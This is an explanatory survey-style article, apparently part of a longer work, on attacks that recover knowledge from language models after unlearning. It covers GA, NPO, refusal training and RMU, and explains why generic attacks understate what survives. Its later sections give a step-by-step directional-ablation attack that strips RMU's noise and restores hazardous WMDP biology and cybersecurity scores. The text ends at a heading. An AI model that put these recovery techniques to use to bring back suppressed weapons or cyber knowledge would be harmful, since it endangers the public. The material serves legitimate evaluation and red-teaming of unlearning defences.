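# Attacks tailored to specific language model unlearning methods

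## What unlearning methods change in a model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on part of its data. Demand for unlearning in large language models has several sources. European data-protection law gives people a right to erasure, authors and publishers object to models that reproduce their text, and some safety researchers want to remove knowledge that helps with biological or cyber attacks before a model is released. Deleting the data and retraining from scratch would work, but it is too expensive for models of the current size. Unlearning methods are a cheaper alternative that adjusts the finished model's weights (the billions of numbers learned in training) with a short extra round of training.

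Unlearning methods often only suppress knowledge, and attacks have restored much of it. The most effective attacks exploit the particular way a method changes a model, so understanding them requires some idea of how a language model internally turns a question into an answer.

### From prompt to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding rule then picks the next token, and the process repeats. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the network and the decoding rule as separate parts of the system. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. Asked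 for the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9, "Lyon" 0.02, and tens of thousands of other tokens tiny probabilities. The model computes this whole ranking, even though only "Paris" appears in the text.

The network is a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it. The vector's values at a given layer are called that layer's activations, or representations. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights called the unembedding matrix maps the vector to logits. Whatever an early layer adds to the stream reaches every later layer, so a disturbance in an early layer can ruin the answer even if all the later layers are unchanged.

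### The forget set and the retain set

Most unlearning methods need a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a harmless version of the problem. They invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each with the help of GPT-4, and trained models on all of them. One question is what genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in (historical fiction). The models must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the rest. Because the authors are fictional, a model can only have learned about them from this data, so it is easy to train a second model on the retain set alone and see how a model without the knowledge behaves.

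To remove hazardous knowledge, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used scientific papers and code repositories as forget sets and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They aimed to use a limited sample of a field to remove all knowledge of it, including facts not in the sample.

### Five training objectives

In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is its answer in the data. A model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The forget and retain sets are $D_f$ and $D_r$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set. Ordinary training minimizes the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is small when the right answer is probable. In each case below, training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize $\mathcal{L}$.

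Gradient ascent (GA) turns ordinary training around:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Gradient ascent (GA) lowers the log-probability of the text to be forgotten, which has no lower limit, so the training has no natural stopping point. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) traced the method's worst failure to this. An example that the model has already forgotten still changes the weights about as much as before, and after a brief improvement the model starts to produce gibberish on all inputs, which they call catastrophic collapse. GA probably leaves the correct answer near the very bottom of the probability ranking, lower than it would be in a model that was never trained on it.

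Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to hold the rest of the model in place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

A similar method replaces the second term with a penalty for any change in the model's output probabilities on the retain set, measured as the KL divergence from the original model. Both methods probably push the answers to forget-set questions far down the model's rankings while leaving the rankings for retain-set questions fairly normal.

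Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) comes from a different tradition. Developers often tune chat models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one dispreferred, with a method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Zhang and colleagues kept only the dispreferred half and put the forget-set answers there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

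Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, which stays frozen as a reference, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how quickly the pressure fades. The added 1 gives the loss a floor: it cannot fall below zero. The gradient, meaning the push that each example exerts on the weights, is the GA gradient multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}}$$

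At the start the two models agree and $W$ is 1. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ falls to about 0.18 when the answer's probability is a tenth of its original value, and to about 0.002 when it is a thousandth, so examples the model has already forgotten have almost no effect on further updates. Smaller values of $\beta$ make $W$ fall more slowly, and as $\beta$ goes to zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. In a simplified setting (logistic regression), Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under GA, but only logarithmically under NPO. Users of NPO usually add a retain term. NPO should leave a fainter trace than GA. The old answer should be clearly less probable than in the original model, but not close to zero, and some of the lost probability may have moved to paraphrases of it. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) call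 this the "squeezing effect" in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*.

Refusal-target training takes the forget-set questions, swaps the answers for "I don't know" or something like it, and trains on them in the ordinary way, together with the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

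Here $y_{\text{idk}}$ is the substitute answer, which Maini and colleagues drew from 100 phrasings. They called the method preference optimization (PO), although it needs no preference pairs and has little in common with NPO. The formula does not include the true answer to a forget-set question. That answer's probability falls only because the refusal takes its place, so the method should leave a refusal at the top of the ranking and the old answer still first among the real answers below it.

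All of the objectives so far act on output probabilities. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with their benchmark, acts on the activations of one layer. In the form that Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give, it reads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\left\|h_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\left\|h_\theta(t)-h_{\text{ref}}(t)\right\|^2\right]$$

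In this formula, $x$ is a text, $|x|$ is its number of tokens, and $t$ is one of those tokens. $h_\theta(t)$ is the token's activation vector at the chosen layer, and $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the corresponding vector in the frozen original model. The double bars with the exponent denote squared distance. The developer draws the unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ in a random direction before training and keeps it fixed. The number $c$ sets the length of the target vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The forget term pushes the activations of every forget-set token toward $c\,\mathbf{u}$, while the retain term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps activations on retain-set text close to their original values.

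Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) analyzed how this steering affects the model's output in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. If the forget term succeeds, the later layers receive $c\,\mathbf{u}$ plus a small error at every position, so they cannot distinguish one question from another, and the logits become noise around a value that does not depend on the text. The model then has low confidence in every token and produces nonsense. They also found that the forget term fails to converge where the original activations are longer than $c$, which makes RMU weak in middle and late layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, scales the target to the length of the activations instead.

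RMU should leave a large component along one direction, $\mathbf{u}$, in the activations on forget-set text, and little sign of it on other text. Two details of the recipe make this trace easier to find. Li and colleagues found it sufficient to update three adjacent layers, so the layers above them, which make up most of the network, are unchanged. The developer also draws each entry of $\mathbf{u}$ from between 0 and 1 before scaling the vector to length one, so all entries are positive. In a model of ordinary width, two such vectors drawn independently have a cosine of about 0.75, whereas vectors drawn without that restriction would be nearly perpendicular. Someone who knows the recipe but has never seen $\mathbf{u}$ can therefore make a fair guess at its direction.

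### Removing knowledge and hiding it

A model can stop giving an answer because it no longer contains the information, or because something keeps the information from reaching the output. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), classifies methods by which of the two their designers intended. It lists gradient ascent (GA), gradient difference and NPO as attempts at removal, and refusal-target training and RMU as attempts at suppression. This classification is helpful, but it only covers intentions, and none of the five formulas contains a term that measures whether information remains in the weights. Gradient ascent, for example, trains the model to give the right answer a low probability, and the model can reach the same loss by losing the fact or by keeping it and suppressing it.

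The usual ideal is a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. For hazardous knowledge, Łucki and colleagues prefer a test that does not depend on ordinary outputs. They consider unlearning to have failed if even one method can recover substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by further training on data largely unrelated to the forgotten subject. The data must be largely unrelated because training on a textbook could teach the model the subject again, whether or not the original knowledge was still there.

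How much the difference between removal and suppression matters depends on the use. Ren and colleagues suggest that a legal duty to delete data may require removal, while a filter against harmful answers may need only suppression. Li and colleagues had in mind a company that keeps the weights private and lets customers query the model, so it is arguably harsh to judge RMU by attacks on the model's internals. Łucki and colleagues concede the mismatch, but reply that such attacks show what is in the weights and that capable models with public weights are now common. This seems right for open models. For a closed model, a successful attack on the internals proves that the knowledge survives, but not that a customer could extract it.

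### Measuring what was lost and what came back

The standard measure of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that the public set has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cover cybersecurity, and the rest cover chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Evaluators normally compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and take the highest as its answer, rather than reading its prose. This yields a score even for a model that would have refused to answer. Evaluators measure general ability the same way on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects.

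Łucki and colleagues report typical figures for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Before unlearning, it scored 64.4% on the biology part of WMDP and 58.1% on MMLU. RMU lowered the biology score to 29.9% and left MMLU at 57.1%. Their NPO model had a similar biology score, 29.5%, but its MMLU score fell to 52.1%. Damage to subjects close to the target can also be hard to see in an overall MMLU score. Li and colleagues found that their method largely preserved college biology scores but sharply lowered virology scores. A high WMDP score shows that a model has relevant factual knowledge, but the model may still lack the reasoning ability to use it.

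To compare attacks across models with different starting points, it helps to express the result as a recovery fraction:

$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{\text{attacked score}-\text{unlearned score}}{\text{original score}-\text{unlearned score}}$$

If a model scored 64% originally, 30% after unlearning and 47% under attack, the attack restored 17 of the 34 lost points, a recovery fraction of 0.5. A fraction of 0 means the attack restored none of the lost points, and 1 means it restored all of them. The measure becomes unreliable when unlearning lowered the score only slightly. Li and colleagues' unlearning method lowered Zephyr's biology score by 36 points but its cybersecurity score by only 18. A random change of two points therefore moves the fraction by about 0.06 in biology and 0.11 in cybersecurity.

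A recovery fraction also doesn't show whether the attack found the knowledge in the model or supplied it. Running the same attack on a retrained control, a model trained without the forget set, can distinguish the two. If the control's score rises just as much, the attack has recovered nothing. Such controls are easy to make when the forget set is about invented authors, but very expensive when it covers biology.

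### Attacks and access

A generic attack is a recovery attempt that an evaluator applies unchanged to any model, regardless of the unlearning method. Examples include a set of known jailbreak prompts and a standard program that searches for a string of characters that breaks down refusals. In a method-aware attack, the evaluator uses the method's objective to work out what trace it should leave in the model, then designs the attack around that trace. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, and they have long held that a defence has not been properly tested until someone who knows how it works has tried to break it.

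An attacker's use of such knowledge depends on their access to the model, which is roughly of three kinds. With text only, the attacker sends prompts and reads replies, like any user of a chat window. With output probabilities, the attacker also sees how the model ranks the tokens it did not choose. The customers Li and colleagues had in mind would have this second kind of access. With weights and activations, which anyone who downloads an open model has, the attacker can read every intermediate vector, alter it while the model runs, or train the model further.

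Knowing the unlearning method is different from having access to the model, though the vocabulary tends to blur the two. Shankar and colleagues, for example, use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows a model's architecture or knows that a certain unlearning procedure was applied, a definition that doesn't specify whether the attacker can see probabilities. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the auditor has both the unlearned model and full knowledge of the algorithm, as well as the forget-set questions with the private details blanked out.

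Detecting these traces requires different levels of access to the model. Refusals and RMU's gibberish are visible in the output text, but the direction behind the gibberish is visible only in the activations. Gradient ascent pushes the unlearned answers to the bottom of the token ranking, so detecting them requires output probabilities for the whole vocabulary. An interface that returns only the few most likely tokens would omit them.

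## Why attacks that ignore the method understate recovery

When an attack brings back part of an unlearned model's knowledge, at least that part was still in the model. More may be there, because a better attack could have found it. Let $R(a)$ be the recovery fraction of an attack $a$, $T$ the attacks an evaluator tried, and $A$ all the attacks possible with the same access. Then

$$\max_{a\in T} R(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A} R(a)$$

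An evaluator measures how much the attacks they tried recover, but wants to know how much the best possible attack could recover. They can't try every attack, because there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Hu and colleagues accept this limit. They define robustness only by whether some auditing procedure exists that brings the error on the forgotten data down to a given level, and they call their own recovery figures an underestimate at best.

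The bound holds only if the attack extracts knowledge from the model rather than supplying it. Che and colleagues therefore optimized each attack to work on any question, so that the search could not force the right answer letter on a particular one.

A failed attack is harder to interpret, because either the knowledge is gone or the attack was wrong for this model. How much the failure shows depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the knowledge was still there. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model still holds a fact, then runs an attack that would expose a surviving fact 90% of the time. If the attack fails, the chance that the fact survives drops to about 9%. If the attack would have worked only 10% of the time, the chance drops only to about 47%.

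### How a generic attack misses

Researchers developed most generic attacks against chat models that refuse. The best-known search program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), looks for a string of characters that makes an agreeable opening to the reply more probable, because a chat model that has begun to comply usually continues. A model unlearned with RMU produces gibberish instead of refusing, and an agreeable opening does not remove the noise that causes the gibberish. GCG can therefore make that opening more probable without making the knowledge easier to extract.

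The noise also interferes with GCG's search. GCG uses gradients to estimate which changes to the prompt would help, and Łucki and colleagues warn that standard versions are sensitive to noise in the residual stream, so these attacks can make noise-based unlearning look more effective than it is.

Many attacks also read only the model's most likely output, which works poorly after gradient ascent. Hu and colleagues compared two attacks on a model that had unlearned invented social insurance numbers through gradient ascent with a KL penalty. Rounding the weights to four bits, which had revived forgotten knowledge in other researchers' experiments, left the error at 1.00, where 0 means perfect recovery. Reading the least likely digits cut the error to 0.11.

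### The same mistake in image classification

Research on image classifiers had the same problem some years earlier. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the gradient of the classifier's loss. Many researchers proposed defences, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing them, reports that others soon showed that most of the original evaluations were incorrect or incomplete.

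Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a common reason. They examined nine defences from one leading conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven made the gradient useless to the attacker. Some included a step with no usable slope, some added randomness, and some ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanished or exploded. The classifiers were about as fragile as before, but the standard attack could no longer find the inputs that fooled them.

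One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones. The encoding jumps from one row to the next, so it has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. Its designers' own attack for such inputs lowered accuracy to 50% on a standard set of small photographs. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the classifier's answer and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Their attack lowered accuracy to 1% with half the permitted distortion. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training (training the network on attacked images) and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced that to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

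Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. The remaining two defences relied on adversarial training, and their claims held up. So a defence can survive a competent adaptive attack, and surviving one is evidence in its favour.

They also listed symptoms of a broken attack, including doing worse with access to the gradient than without it, and sometimes failing even when allowed to change the image without limit. Thermometer encoding had shown the first symptom in its designers' own tests, where images crafted against a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger attack with full access left it at 80%.

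Researchers took the advice, and the share of defences published with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen recent defences, most of which had been tested this way, and circumvented all thirteen without needing new techniques. Often the designers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one. In other cases the attack's objective was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimizer would have failed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen and that evaluators must tune an adaptive attack to each defence.

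Both errors have counterparts in unlearning. GCG searches for a prompt that makes the model begin its response agreeably, which is a poor stand-in for recovering knowledge from an RMU model. Looking for the answer among the lowest-ranked tokens is an attack tailored to gradient ascent, but it would be pointless against refusal-target training, which leaves the true answer near the top of the ranking.

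Unlearning, however, lacks a check that is available for image attacks. An image attack with no limit on distortion must succeed, so if it fails, the attack is faulty. An unlearning attack that doesn't teach the model the missing knowledge should fail if that knowledge is really gone, so its failure doesn't show that the attack is faulty. Training on the forget set is the closest equivalent to an unlimited attack, but it would succeed against any model, even one that never had the knowledge.

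Scoring differs too. Athalye and colleagues suggest running many attacks and counting the best result for each image. On a four-option test, that rule would count lucky guesses as successes, because five independent random guesses include the right answer about 76% of the time. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that security problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate with language models than with images. Unlearning seems to be an example, because people disagree about what it means for a model to have forgotten something, whereas a wrong label on an image is easy to see.

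### Testing unlearned models through prompts

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, using only prompts. Their version of LLMU combined gradient ascent with a KL penalty on retain-set text, but left out the term that trains the model toward random answers. They applied both methods to two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, and kept versions that scored below 20% on the forgotten subject but above 50% on MMLU. For Zephyr with RMU on the WMDP data, they used the model Li and colleagues had released.

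The same prompts were used on both methods. Some put five solved multiple-choice questions from another subject, such as physics or law, before the real question. Others translated the question, turned it into a poem or replaced its technical terms with common words. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the biology part of WMDP with the best prompt for each model. The last column gives the result of a separate test, in which Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned the unlearned models for 1,000 steps on ordinary web text.

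| Model and method | Original | Unlearned | Best prompt | Recovery fraction, best prompt | After fine-tuning on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 0.14 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 | 0.28 | 65.7 |
| Llama, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 0.51 | 72.7 |
| Llama, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 0.17 | 72.0 |

The prompts appear to have restored a modest share of the knowledge, but for RMU even that overstates the recovery. Several of the unlearned scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models often gave no answer and a missing answer counted as wrong. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only the questions each model answered, which separates missing answers from wrong ones. Zephyr with RMU answered about 37% of the questions before the best prompt and about 91% with it, but its accuracy on those it answered fell from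 39.1% to 32.1%. Its score therefore rose because it answered more questions. Even then, it only reached the 29.9% that Łucki and colleagues had measured without any attack, using the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters.

The LLMU results are stronger evidence that knowledge survives unlearning. When the question was in Hindi, the Llama model answered about 77% of the time instead of 5%, and 48.6% of those answers were right. The largest gain in the study, a 1750% rise in cybersecurity accuracy, took the score only from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below chance.

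The fine-tuning results show that RMU did not remove most of the knowledge, although an evaluator with only the prompt results could reasonably have concluded that it did. Fine-tuning on web text, which teaches a model very little about hazardous biology, returned all four models to roughly their original scores, in most cases within 100 steps. In work from about the same time, Łucki and colleagues restored RMU's biology score to 64.7% by altering activations while the model ran, without changing any weights.

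Fine-tuning on web text is also a generic attack, so part of the shortfall in prompt tests comes from the attacker's limited access to the model rather than from ignorance of the unlearning method. Che and colleagues measured the effect of access across eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, using five attacks on the prompt and six on the activations or weights. The original model scored 70% on WMDP biology.

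| Method | Unlearned | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Gradient difference appears to resist prompt attacks almost fully but gives almost no protection against the other attacks. Some of the fine-tuning attacks used biology papers, so they may have added a little new knowledge as well as recovering what was unlearned. TAR, which was designed to resist fine-tuning, withstood the attacks best, but the TAR model often had trouble producing fluent text.

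An attacker who knows the unlearning method can recover more of the removed knowledge, even by changing only the prompt. Łucki and colleagues adapted a prompt search to RMU and reached a recovery fraction of about 0.70 on Zephyr, compared with 0.18 for the best of Che and colleagues' ready-made prompt attacks on Llama. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the models differ.

### Methods that leave the weights alone

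Prompt-based unlearning leaves the original model unchanged and alters the prompt before it reaches the network. Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO), for example, uses a small classifier to detect questions about the forgotten subject, then adds noise to the vectors that represent the question's tokens. Ren and colleagues list related methods that put worked examples into the prompt or retrieve an instruction to keep certain material confidential.

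Decoding-based unlearning changes what happens after the network. Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD) trains a second, auxiliary model that remembers the forget set, and subtracts its logits from those of the original:

$$z(x) = z_{\text{orig}}(x) - \kappa\, z_{\text{aux}}(x)$$

Here $\kappa$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a user asks what genre an invented author writes in. The original model might give "historical" a logit of 9 and "romance" 5, while the auxiliary model gives them 8 and 1. With $\kappa = 1$, the corrected logits are 1 and 4, so the system answers "romance".

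Anyone who has the weights can run the network without the added part. Removing ECO's classifier, or setting $\kappa$ to zero, restores the original model exactly, so the recovery fraction is 1. The attacker only needs to know that the method works this way, and doesn't have to do any search or training. Hu and colleagues conclude that such methods mask information rather than remove it, and don't satisfy the European right to erasure. They also place Who's Harry Potter (WHP), an early method by Eldan and Russinovich, in the decoding group. That is doubtful, because Eldan and Russinovich used the combined predictions of two models as fine-tuning targets, and fine-tuning changes the weights.

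ECO also shows that a high benchmark score does not mean knowledge has been removed from a model's weights. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that it achieves the best results on WMDP, although it leaves the weights unchanged. They regard it as a safety filter that returns noise instead of a refusal. In their view, it shifts the problem from defending a large model to defending a small classifier, which an attacker could try to fool from outside. They ran no experiments on this.

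### Which access should count

A company that runs ECO on its own servers can reply that customers can't remove the classifier. The same argument is available for RMU, which Li and colleagues meant for closed models, including ones that customers may fine-tune. The provider can apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before anyone uses the result, so an attacker can't change the weights after unlearning. Li and colleagues also reported that fine-tuning on the forget set brings the knowledge back. On this view, attacks on the weights don't refute anything RMU's designers claimed. The image research gives this view some support, since Athalye and colleagues tested every defence under the level of attacker access that its designers claimed it could withstand.

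Łucki and colleagues reply that tests of outputs can't show what is left in the weights. This argument is strong when a developer claims to have deleted knowledge, but weaker when the developer claims only that customers won't get certain answers.

Che and colleagues argue that evaluators can use attacks on weights to test closed models too, as a stand-in for prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. In their experiments, models that were more vulnerable to fine-tuning or altered activations also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Fine-tuning generally recovered more than the best prompt attack did, and it took less computation. A model that resists fine-tuning would therefore probably resist new prompt attacks too. But to represent new prompt attacks, the study used five existing ones that the researchers had held back, so the pattern may not extend to a different kind of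 attack.

Restricting an attacker's access is different from assuming the attacker doesn't know the method. Athalye and colleagues argue that a credible test should at least give the attacker the network's design, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries. That seems right for unlearning, where most of the methods are public. A provider can reasonably ask evaluators to work without the weights, but the evaluators should still design their prompts around the method. However, a July 2026 survey by Shankar and colleagues found that TOFU, WMDP and two other common benchmarks all use fixed prompts, and that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against an attacker who has the weights and knows the method.

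## Removing the noise that RMU adds to activations

RMU uses the same target vector, $c\,\mathbf{u}$, for every token and every question on a subject, so an attacker who measures it once can remove it from the activations on any later question. Whether this restores knowledge depends on what else remains in the residual stream.

An RMU model's activations are likely to carry most of their original content with a large constant added. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which RMU updates three layers and changes only the matrix through which each layer's feed-forward part writes its output. In Zephyr-7B these are layers 5, 6 and 7 of 32, counting from 0, so earlier layers have already written a good deal about the question into the residual stream. Fully meeting the training objective would leave nothing useful there, but a layer can only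 add to the stream. The edited layers would therefore have to write $c\,\mathbf{u}$ and also cancel everything already there, differently for each token. Writing a large constant is probably much easier to learn than cancelling.

### The trace in the activations

In July 2024 two researchers ran Zephyr-7B and its RMU version on the same hazardous prompts and compared their activations at the last token. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was high in the early layers, then dropped sharply at the output of layer 7. The length of the RMU model's activation vectors also jumped there. Both changes are expected, because RMU's objective applies its forget term at layer 7.

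Łucki and colleagues also compared the activations of different tokens within a single biology question at the same layer. The first 22 tokens had clearly different activations. From the 23rd, a fragment of a technical term, nearly all tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with one another, apart from a few formatting tokens at the end. The original model had no such block of similar activations. So the noise starts at one token and continues for the rest of the prompt. Later layers transform it along with everything else, and by the end of the network the average similarity is only about 0.3.

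The figure of 0.8 allows a rough estimate of how much room is left for content. Suppose each noisy activation is a shared vector of length $s$ plus a token-specific remainder of length $e$, and the remainders are perpendicular to the shared vector and to each other. Two tokens then have cosine

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

which equals 0.8 when $e$ is half of $s$. Even at a cosine of 0.95, the remainder would be almost a quarter as long as the noise. That is enough to hold information about the question, although the later layers cannot use it while the noise is there.

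### Directional ablation step by step

Directional ablation removes the component of a model's activations along one chosen direction. Earlier research used it to stop chat models from refusing requests. To use it against RMU, the attacker first has to find the direction of the noise. In the basic version, this requires the unlearned model, the original model and some prompts on the forgotten subject.

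The attacker runs both models on the same prompts and records the activations at a layer $\ell$. With $N$ recorded tokens, the difference in means is

$$\mathbf{r}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} h^{\text{RMU}}_\ell(t) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} h^{\text{orig}}_\ell(t)$$

Both models read the same tokens, so the content they share cancels out. What remains is the average change that RMU made, which should be close to $c\,\mathbf{u}$ at layer 7. Dividing $\mathbf{r}_\ell$ by its length gives a unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_\ell$. When the RMU model answers a new question, the attacker replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with

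$$h' = h - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}_\ell\cdot h)\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}_\ell$$

The dot product measures how far $h$ extends along the noise direction, and the subtraction removes that component. The attack requires no training and does not change the weights. An attacker who uses one direction for the whole network can also make the change permanent by applying the same projection to every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream.

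A small example shows what the projection preserves and what it loses. Suppose a developer has used RMU on a model that could answer questions about an invented author, and that each activation has three numbers instead of several thousand. One question is about the author's genre and another is about the author's birthplace. RMU adds the vector (6, 8, 0) to the activations for both.

| | Genre question | Birthplace question | Cosine between the two |
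|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 1, −2) | −0.80 |
| After RMU | (7, 8, 2) | (6, 9, −2) | 0.92 |
| After ablation | (0.64, −0.48, 2) | (−0.48, 0.36, −2) | −1.00 |

The mean activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0) in the original model and (6.5, 8.5, 0) in the RMU model. The difference is (6, 8, 0), which has length 10, so $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The genre question's activation has a component of 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 8 = 10.6 along that direction. Subtracting 10.6 times $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, or (6.36, 8.48, 0), leaves (0.64, −0.48, 2). The third number, which best distinguishes the two questions, is unchanged. The result differs slightly from the original activation because the projection also removed the original's own component of 0.6 along the noise direction. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so losing one usually does little harm.

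The attack would fail if RMU had replaced both activations with (6, 8, 0), because the two questions would then have identical activations before and after the projection, and no later layer could distinguish them. A successful ablation is therefore evidence that training did not achieve its objective.

Łucki and colleagues had to exclude a few outlying tokens, such as the beginning-of-text marker, from the averages because their activations in Zephyr are so far from all others that they distort the mean.

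### A shallow and a deep part of forgetting

The researchers who found the jump at layer 7 also ran the first ablation. They estimated one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, then removed both from the activations throughout the network. The RMU model again wrote coherent text on hazardous prompts, and its activations became much more like those of the original model. On WMDP, the attack restored about 71% of the lost points in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity.

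They concluded that RMU has a shallow effect and a deep one. The shallow effect is the noise, which ablation removes. The deep effect is whatever prevents recovery of the remaining 29% of the biology gap and 55% of the cybersecurity gap after the noise is gone. They suggested that this happens because RMU training changes what a neuron writes to the stream but not what makes it fire. Some neurons that fire on hazardous text presumably used to write something useful and now write noise instead, so removing the noise would not restore their old contribution. This hypothesis is reasonable, but their preliminary experiments on it were inconclusive.

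The interpretation treated everything that one attack failed to recover as forgotten, but an attack with a better estimate of the noise might recover more.

### A separate direction for each layer

Łucki and colleagues got that better estimate by computing a separate difference in means at every layer and removing each direction at its own layer. This raised the RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%. Its cybersecurity score rose from 27.7% to 41.6%, compared with 42.6% originally, a recovery fraction of 0.93. General ability did not suffer, with MMLU at 57.1% before the attack and 57.3% after it. They report that the single-direction attack reached 54.2% in biology, a recovery fraction of 0.70, close to the first researchers' 71%.

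This removes most of the case that RMU's unlearning has a deep part, at least as far as WMDP can measure it. Ablation only deletes a component of the activations, and a handful of average directions can't contain the answers to 1,273 biology questions, so the knowledge must have been in the RMU model's weights. The first attack seems to have left 29% unrecovered because one direction fitted the noise poorly, rather than because the model had lost that knowledge. Some of the improvement may also come from the prompts, because Łucki and colleagues estimated their directions on multiple-choice questions in the style of the benchmark.

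Tests on subsets of layers suggest why removing a single direction fell short. Removing the directions at layers 5, 6 and 7 alone was enough to recover all the knowledge, so the 24 layers above need no correction. Removing only the direction at layer 7 gave 56.7%. By that point, layers 6 and 7 have already processed a noisy stream, and their errors stay in it after the projection. The noise also builds up over three separately trained layers, and there is no reason for it to point in exactly the same direction after each one.

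The benchmark gap that motivated the deep hypothesis has disappeared, but a version of the hypothesis could still be true. The neurons that RMU repurposed may have held details that aren't needed to answer a four-option question. Two models with the same multiple-choice score can give different answers in prose, and in the first experiment the ablated model wrote fluent replies that differed from the original's.

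### Attacking without the original model

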